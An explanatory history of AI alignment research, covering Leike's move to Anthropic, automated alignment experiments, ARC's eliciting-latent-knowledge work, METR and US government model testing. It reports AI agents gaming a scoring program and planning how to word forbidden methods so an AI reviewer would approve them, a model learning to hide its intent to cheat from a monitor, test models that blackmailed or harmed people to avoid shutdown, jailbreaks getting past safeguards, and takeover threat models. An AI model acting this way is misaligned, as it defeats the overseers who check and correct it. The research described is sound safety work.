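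Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power started. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after that, and he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning, which fits Murati's answer better. Both accounts may be true, since if nobody planned to keep the promise, the team would have depended heavily on a powerful person to defend it.

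The promise still had some effect. Leike told The New Yorker it was "a pretty effective retention tool". The team also published its weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023, though one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

### What Leike took to Anthropic

On May 28, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. His new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research" (quoted in The Verge, *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*). These had been Superalignment's main research topics.

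| Part of Superalignment | At Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI help for people judging hard tasks | On Leike's list; Anthropic had already published on it in 2022 |
| Training a strong model with a weaker supervisor | On his list |
| A human-level automated alignment researcher | On his list |
| Searching inside the network for signs of trouble | Not on his list; Chris Olah's team already did this |
| Training misaligned models on purpose, to test the checks | Not on his list; Evan Hubinger's team already did this |
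| A fixed share of computing and a four-year deadline | No such promise in the announcement |

Anthropic was a convenient place for Leike to continue the programme. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues there, including Amodei and Brown, had studied scalable oversight by testing whether people could answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. Weak-to-strong generalization was the topic most closely tied to OpenAI, but the 2023 paper was public and anyone could repeat its experiments.

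Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, also moved; *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists him at Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had written its 2022 alignment plan with Leike and Jeffrey Wu, announced in August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. He left after about six months. Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, also co-authors of the weak-to-strong paper, stayed at OpenAI and published alignment research there in 2025.

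### Results on weak supervision

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen, Leike and colleagues tried to train models without any supervisor at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* starts from the idea that a strong model may already know the right answers, so the problem is to find them. The method searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling each of two answers as better than the other. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of $P(D)$.

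On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones. The team also used the method to train a reward model without human choices, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both did better than versions trained on human labels. The 2017 reward model had learned the goal only from people's comparisons, whereas this one relied on what a language model had already learned. The method fails when the model has no existing concept of the goal, for example when the goal is to match an arbitrary taste in poems.

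In the April 2026 experiment, nine AI agents far outperformed two human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem, but they had some human help. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and scored lower. More detailed instructions didn't help, and agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than those that planned their own experiments.

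In one of the agents' simpler ideas, the strong model arranges the training examples by similarity, and an agent checks whether each of the weak supervisor's labels matches those of its neighbours. A label that disagrees with its neighbours is more likely to be a mistake. The agent combined this check with three others, trained the strong model on the better half of the examples, and recovered 75% of the gap.

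The agents could send their answers to a scoring program without limit, and they abused this too. They changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak supervisor nor the strong model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. A cap on submissions stopped them only when it was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

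The experiment used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than any commercial model. One of the best methods brought no clear gain on a full-size Claude model. Wen and colleagues suspected the cause was how they had asked that model for its opinion, since they had tried only the simplest way. They also warned that agents tend to find tricks that suit a particular model and dataset.

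### Agents that repair other models

In August 2026 Kirchner, though not Leike, co-wrote a larger study with Chen and others. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result.

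The agents tried to raise the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap ($0.3/0.6$). The agents had several tests for each failure, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when scores are uneven. Scores of 0.81 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.41 but a geometric mean of 0.09. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

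The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this, and concluded only that agents can supply promising methods in large numbers for people to refine. An agent cost about \$4 an hour, and the researchers were paid \$150.

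Another experiment came closer to Leike's proposal at OpenAI that each generation of AI help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours and about 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. But the early version had already had some alignment training, the two models were close in ability, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

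Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was mild, with an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score by chance. In a few cases, an agent planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the AI reviewer would approve it. The team noted that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might succeed.

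They also worried about speed. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and testing for those would take days too. Alignment research could then speed up less than capabilities research, which was already the main objection to Leike's plan in 2022.

### Leike's view of the problem

Progress has been slowest on scalable oversight, the topic Leike has worked on longest. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that his team had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" without getting far. These tasks have no clear right answer, like judging the novel in his 2018 proposal. The team doesn't know why its methods haven't helped. Its best guess is that careful reasoning isn't much use on the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable labels, so an assistant that reasons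 for the judge adds little.

Leike was nevertheless more optimistic than ever. Early in 2025, heavy use of reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated on tests, which made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. By the end of the year, he thought the memo had aged badly. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by having one AI put a model in tempting situations and another judge the model's behaviour. On this measure, the models of late 2025 were much better than those released in May. Some of the remedies were simple. For example, a modest amount of extra training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, harming people to avoid being shut down or replaced.

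Leike thinks the hard problem begins when people can no longer understand what a model is doing. They would then be improving a score on a test they could not look at or fully trust. As in 2022, he wants to leave that problem to an automated researcher. He expects to be able to check its work because alignment research is his team's field. Claude already writes almost all of the team's research code. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

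One reader of the essay objected that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and none of them will notice. Every step also requires judgement, from choosing what to plot to deciding which results look interesting, so people can't check only the fuzzy parts and trust the rest. Leike's suggestion that models replicate one another's most interesting results would catch bad luck and coding errors, but not mistakes that all the copies make.

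Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, he agreed that current models are mostly well aligned. But he argued that this is weak evidence about the future, because every kind of misalignment seen so far has been easy to detect. Models that blackmailed people in tests, for example, wrote out their reasons in plain language. He is most concerned about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and may produce a model that has lasting goals of its own and behaves well in training to protect them. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that this would be catastrophic. He wrote in 2025 that developers had barely begun such training, so the danger remained untested.

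Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doesn't want to depend on it. Critics had already called Leike's plan circular. Hubinger adds that people who haven't worked on the hard problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or whether its answers are any good. There may also be too little time at the end if companies are racing. The August study doesn't resolve his concerns, because all ten failures it covered were ones a test could already detect.

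By September 2026 Hubinger was blunter in public. After Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science. Earlier in the year, Transformer had described Leike as holding that position. It isn't clear whether they share the job or Hubinger replaced Leike. Leike's team still works on his three topics from 2024, and has added protection against jailbreaks.

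Benton, a co-author of the April study, has also left Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to invest too little in safety. Leike had blamed OpenAI's priorities and moved to a competitor, whereas Benton is joining METR to evaluate the companies from outside.

### OpenAI's alignment work without Leike

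Schulman took over the scientific leadership of OpenAI's alignment work in May 2024, then left for Anthropic less than three months later. In late August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half the company's staff working on AGI safety had gone. In September OpenAI created a small Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, meant to keep the company's work true to its mission. In October it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, and in February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment too. Neither team had taken over Superalignment's technical programme. According to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

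The research continued in several places. In June 2024, a month after Leike left, OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, with Leike as the last author. The paper extended the 2022 work on written critiques from summaries to computer code. The team trained a model to find bugs, partly using bugs that people had inserted on purpose. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also flagged some problems that didn't exist. People working with the model did this less often than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

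In March 2025 Baker, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one by reading its written reasoning. GPT-4o caught much more cheating this way than by looking at the stronger model's actions alone, because the stronger model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat. When the team penalised it for writing this, it eventually learned to cheat without stating its intent. This is another form of scalable oversight, in which the supervisor relies on the stronger model's reasoning being honest as well as on its own judgement. In December, Joglekar and colleagues described a way to train a model to add a separate confession to its answer, with a reward that depends only on whether the confession is honest.

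OpenAI also kept the idea of an automated researcher. In October 2025 Altman set a goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work on AI research in general, rather than on alignment as Superalignment had planned, and so could speed up progress in capabilities, as critics of Leike's plan had expected. Anthropic is automating its capabilities research as well, so the two companies differ less on this than Leike's departure might suggest.

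OpenAI therefore lost the team, its two leaders and the promise of computing power, but it kept people who could continue the research. They turned mostly to supervising the models OpenAI was already building, as Altman and Brockman had said they wanted. The two companies still use each other's work. Anthropic's agents measured their success on the weak-to-strong problem with a formula from OpenAI's 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues suggest training future agents on tests that Melody Guan and co-workers at OpenAI published in 2025, to make the agents easier to monitor for cheating.

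## Paul Christiano founds the Alignment Research Center, 2021

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, about a month after the company announced Amodei's departure, and Jan Leike took over his team. In April, Christiano introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical research, in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021). He was its only researcher. ARC later started a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities. That project became METR, which examined Anthropic in 2026.

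### Prosaic alignment

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, according to Filan (2021). METR's short profile *Paul Christiano* says he led the research for the 2017 paper. He had set out the thinking behind it seven months earlier in a blog post, "Prosaic AI alignment". He used "prosaic" AGI to mean AI that can do what people do but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. One example might be a large neural network trained by reinforcement learning with enough computing power.

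He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He gave several reasons:

1. Nobody knew how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning can pursue a reward that a computer can calculate, but people had no way to turn their wishes into one.
2. Building the system wouldn't teach researchers much that they needed for alignment, so they had little reason to wait.
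3. AGI that arrived soon would more likely be prosaic, and early alignment work would then matter more. He guessed that an hour of it was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years.
4. If AGI turned out differently, it would probably still use many of the same techniques.

To show what could go wrong, he imagined a learning system that runs a company for profit. While the system is weak, its owners and the law can control it. A much more powerful system might find that extorting rivals and manipulating governments is profitable, and its owners would have no easy way to make it pursue anything other than profit. Developers could agree to build only limited systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

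Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible and that safe AI required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem can't be solved. If they were right, strong evidence of the impossibility would be valuable, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

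In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a retrospective on the post's tenth anniversary, Morgan S (2026) calls the post a foundational text for a field that has become steadily more experimental. Christiano thinks the post describes the AI of 2026 well. His main regret is that it concentrated on inventing methods and underrated the scientific study of how trained systems behave.

### Iterated amplification

The 2017 paper's method required people to judge behaviour directly, which they can't do if the task is too complicated. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. A person answers a question with the help of a model $M$, and the two together are called $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$,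 the "amplified" model. A new model then learns to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and the process repeats.

Suppose a table lists, for each town on a delivery van's route, the town that comes next. Someone wants to know where the van will be after eight stops, but can only look up one stop at a time.

1. The person answers one-stop questions from the table, and the model learns to give the same answers.
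2. To find out where a van leaving Ashby will be after two stops, the person asks the model for the next stop after Ashby. It answers "Brent". The person asks for the next stop after Brent, and it answers "Corby". The model then learns to answer the original question with "Corby" in one step.
3. To answer a four-stop question, the person asks the model two two-stop questions. The model learns the result.
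4. To answer an eight-stop question, the person asks two four-stop questions.

The person never needs to ask more than two questions, but the distance doubles each round. After $r$ rounds the model can answer questions about $2^{r-1}$ stops, so 21 rounds would cover about a million. Someone working alone would have to look up every stop.

The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic problems, including one much like this. They showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way without any outside reward. But the researchers knew how to split these problems neatly into parts. It is much less clear how to split a question such as whether a new law would do more good than harm. A wrong answer to an easy question can also spoil the answers to harder ones built on it.

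### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano wrote that he had worked on RLHF partly to make methods like amplification possible, all of which need expensive human feedback. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI this way was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that the simple version worked, then study where it failed.

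Christiano says he had considered using only simulated feedback in the 2017 paper, to show that a practical amount was enough. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano then hoped to have a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early attempt with Alec Radford in mid-2017, using an older type of language model, didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started the larger team that succeeded, and Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind.

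Christiano expected RLHF to fail in two ways. People might not be able to tell whether an action's consequences are good. A system might also behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it. He thought it was unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society. He also didn't think all work on RLHF counted as progress on alignment.

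The main objection was that RLHF had mostly made AI more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about \$10 billion of extra investment. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

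Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by GPT-4's release at the latest.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement when they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at \$200 billion to \$500 billion, so \$10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole, and guessed that his own work at OpenAI had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. Habryka thought the harm was greater, because much of the extra money would go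 directly towards building AGI and the release might have intensified the race.

Habryka later pointed to the hostile early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. If the guess was right, imitation might not have been good enough for a commercial product. Another commenter noted that people were impressed by Character.AI, whose chatbots seemed to rely mostly on imitation and prompts.

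In Christiano's 2020 summarisation results, imitation did much worse than preference training, which supports Habryka on one point. The results don't show how much RLHF added to ChatGPT's popularity, since the product was also free and easy to use.

Another reader pointed out that if the researchers escape blame for speeding up AI because someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, they also lose most of their credit for helping safety. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. On that view, the 2017 authors deserve some of the credit and some of the blame.

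### Why he left OpenAI

Christiano said he left OpenAI to return to theory. Unlike Amodei and Leike later, he didn't cite a dispute with its leaders. He then spent a few months planning, doing some research and taking time off. He was optimistic that theoretical work would produce large improvements in alignment within a few years and that leading AI companies would adopt them. He planned to build a small team and eventually test its ideas.

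Christiano took little of OpenAI's RLHF work to ARC, since the models, the labellers and most of the team stayed at OpenAI under Leike. At ARC, he worked mainly on a problem that more or better human feedback might not solve.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the problem that an AI system may know something it doesn't tell people. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* describes the aim as getting the system to communicate such knowledge honestly.

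The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans that end with the diamond in view. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The system might predict the theft correctly, but people watching the predicted video would see nothing wrong. The grasping robot of 2017 had also exploited people's reliance on what the camera showed.

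An obvious solution is to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. Researchers would train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using the first part's internal calculations. They would reward correct answers in cases where people are sure of the truth. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

| Situation | Reporter that says what the system knows | Reporter that says what people would believe |
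|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Obvious theft | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

People can reliably label only the first two situations, so training gives no reason to prefer the honest reporter. If they mistakenly label the third "It's there", training favours the dishonest one, and more data of the same kind won't help.

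The researchers tested ideas by having one person propose a training method and another imagine a case in which it would fail. If the case was plausible, they changed the method or dropped it.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give people AI assistants when they label examples | They would notice more hidden thefts | The system may know things that people and their assistants can't work out |
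| Prefer the simpler reporter | Reading out a fact may be simpler than simulating a person | If the system represents the world very differently from people, translating may be more complicated |
| Prefer the faster reporter | Simulating a person's reasoning takes time | Translating a very detailed picture of the world may take longer |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | False answers should be less useful | The reporter could hide useful information in the wording of false answers |

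The first of these failures is a problem for amplification and for Leike's recursive reward modelling, because both depend on people with AI assistants. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out \$274,000, but nobody solved the problem.

ARC's test was very strict, since a method that fails in an imagined case might still work on every system people build. Leike's teams chose to run experiments instead. Christiano was strict because a reporter that learns to say what people would believe gives answers that look right in every test people can check. Developers would then need some other reason to trust it.

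### From the diamond to mechanistic explanations

ARC next tried to distinguish the two cases by the reasons for a prediction. Normally, the system predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because the diamond is in the vault. If a picture of the diamond in front of the lens is hiding a theft, the system makes the same prediction because of the picture. A method that explained the normal prediction could raise an alarm when that explanation no longer applied, even if nobody understood the new reason.

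This requires a way to explain what a neural network does. Many interpretability researchers look for small circuits that perform recognisable jobs inside a network. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the hope of building a library of such circuits and interpreting a whole network as a combination of them. ARC wants explanations that a computer can find and use, whether or not people can follow them. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed basing these explanations on the kind of estimates mathematicians make without a full proof. Researchers would treat quantities as unrelated unless they knew a reason to connect them, and revise the estimate when they found one.

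In 2025 Neyman published a conjecture that makes one of ARC's assumptions precise. The conjecture is, roughly, that a very unlikely pattern in a computation always has an explanation. It involves a reversible circuit, a computation that turns each string of $3n$ bits into a string of the same length, with a different output for each input. The question is whether any input that ends in $n$ zeros has an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

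There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit behaved randomly, each output would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of ending in $n$ zeros, so the expected number of matches is

$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$$

The chance of no match is about $e^{-2^n}$. With $n = 10$, there are about a million inputs and 1,024 expected matches, and the chance of none is about one in $10^{445}$. If a circuit has no matches, something about its structure must prevent them. Neyman conjectures that every such circuit has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check.

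The explanation doesn't have to be a full proof, because the program may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. The conjecture is only that explanations exist, whereas ARC needs a practical way to find them.

In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny networks as a challenge, and the results show how hard this is. One network reads ten numbers and says which is the second largest. It has only 432 parameters, about 400 million times fewer than GPT-3. ARC's researchers could explain smaller versions but only partly understood this one. They asked others to estimate its accuracy by analysing the parameters, as precisely as someone could by running it on random examples with the same amount of computing. If a network is right 95% of the time, the typical error from running $N$ examples is

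$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{N}}$$

or about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. Running examples is good enough for ordinary accuracy. An explanation could also help predict how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, such as when it believes it is no longer in training.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. He thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup. ARC plans to find explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then train it to behave better. He is confident that explanations exist, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that ARC can find them efficiently. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work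 over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Some readers thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. One argued that most current alignment work just adjusts the tasks and rewards used in training, and saw little reason to expect this to work on a superintelligence. Christiano acknowledged a different argument against ARC, that existing methods may be good enough in principle but developers may apply them badly. In that case, helping developers use them properly would do more good than a new theory. He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down.

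### From ARC's evaluations to METR

In 2022 ARC started a second project, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. It ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The researchers tested whether the models could act on their own, for example by getting money, copying themselves to other computers and avoiding shutdown. They concluded that these versions could not do so reliably, although they managed some of the steps.

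Anthropic credited ARC Evals with helping to develop the commitments in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, particularly those on testing for autonomous abilities. So both Christiano's organisation and the people who had left OpenAI with Amodei contributed to the policy.

In December 2023, ARC Evals became an independent non-profit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Christiano served as an adviser and board member but no longer has any role there. METR has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. In March 2025, it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for software tasks.

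### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

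METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
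| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR offered two possible reasons why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

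METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to less well-defined work.

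METR's access to unreleased models was important. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, whereas the internal models show sustained acceleration. He also says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

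Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones relied on redacted evidence.

METR questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who had written the diamond report with Christiano and now works at METR, was more definite. In November, after reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". Shortly afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold.

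## Paul Christiano in the US government and on OpenAI's board, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute was a few months old and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Christiano tested companies' models there but had no power to stop their release. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, the company he left in 2021. He sits on a committee that can halt OpenAI's releases.

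### Head of AI safety at NIST

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano would design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He would also contribute guidance on running these tests and reducing the risks found. His staff page, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), lists the same duties. The institute couldn't license a model or block its release, and it could test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent.

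In March 2024, before Raimondo announced the appointment, the technology site VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over it. They objected to Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the distant future should count for a great deal in today's decisions. They feared these links would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat also reported that the choice had come directly from Raimondo and that the hiring process was rushed.

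VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources, and no employee objected under their own name. No wave of resignations followed. Its article is reasonable evidence that some people at NIST were angry, but it doesn't show how many, or whether they would have worked with him.

NIST went ahead with the appointment. In the announcement, Raimondo called the new appointees "the best in their fields" and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said she was very pleased to welcome them, but neither mentioned the objections.

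Christiano also had unusually close ties to the companies he would test. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, and since 2023 he had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that he and Dario Amodei once lived together.

Christiano gave up the Trust seat when he joined the institute, and he has since said that he owned no OpenAI equity by then. These steps dealt with his formal duties to Anthropic and any financial interest in OpenAI, but not with his friendships or an exit agreement he had signed with OpenAI and didn't discuss publicly until 2026.

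### The agreements and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

The two institutes first used this access together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They compared it with the previous version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and published their results in November.

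| Area | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Research questions that need practical laboratory knowledge, some with bioinformatics software | Below human experts on most tasks; the software helped considerably with DNA and protein sequences |
| Hacking, US test | 40 public challenges | Solved 32.5%; the best comparison model solved 35% |
| Hacking, UK test | 47 challenges, 32 of them private | Solved 36% at apprentice level; the best comparison model solved 29% |
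| AI development, US test | Make another machine-learning model better or faster, scored from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result) | Average of 57%; the best comparison model averaged 48% |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks | The jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases |

The scores of 32.5% and 35% in the American hacking test represent 13 and 14 solved challenges, a difference too small to suggest that either model was better at hacking. The British test may be more informative because its private challenges can't have appeared in a model's training text.

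The safeguards result was worse for Anthropic, because the jailbreaks were publicly available. But the testers examined only the defences built into the model, and other systems of the time had similar weaknesses. Both institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, and that readers shouldn't treat the findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Outsiders saw the results only after the release.

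In December the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of the same 40 public challenges. ARC's evaluation team had mostly tested whether a model could survive and gather resources without human help. The government testers focused on biology, hacking and AI development, which fitted the institute's national-security role.

### The change to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February. On June 3 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that governments had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

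The new centre kept the voluntary agreements and the testing. Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new tasks of looking for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and opposing foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

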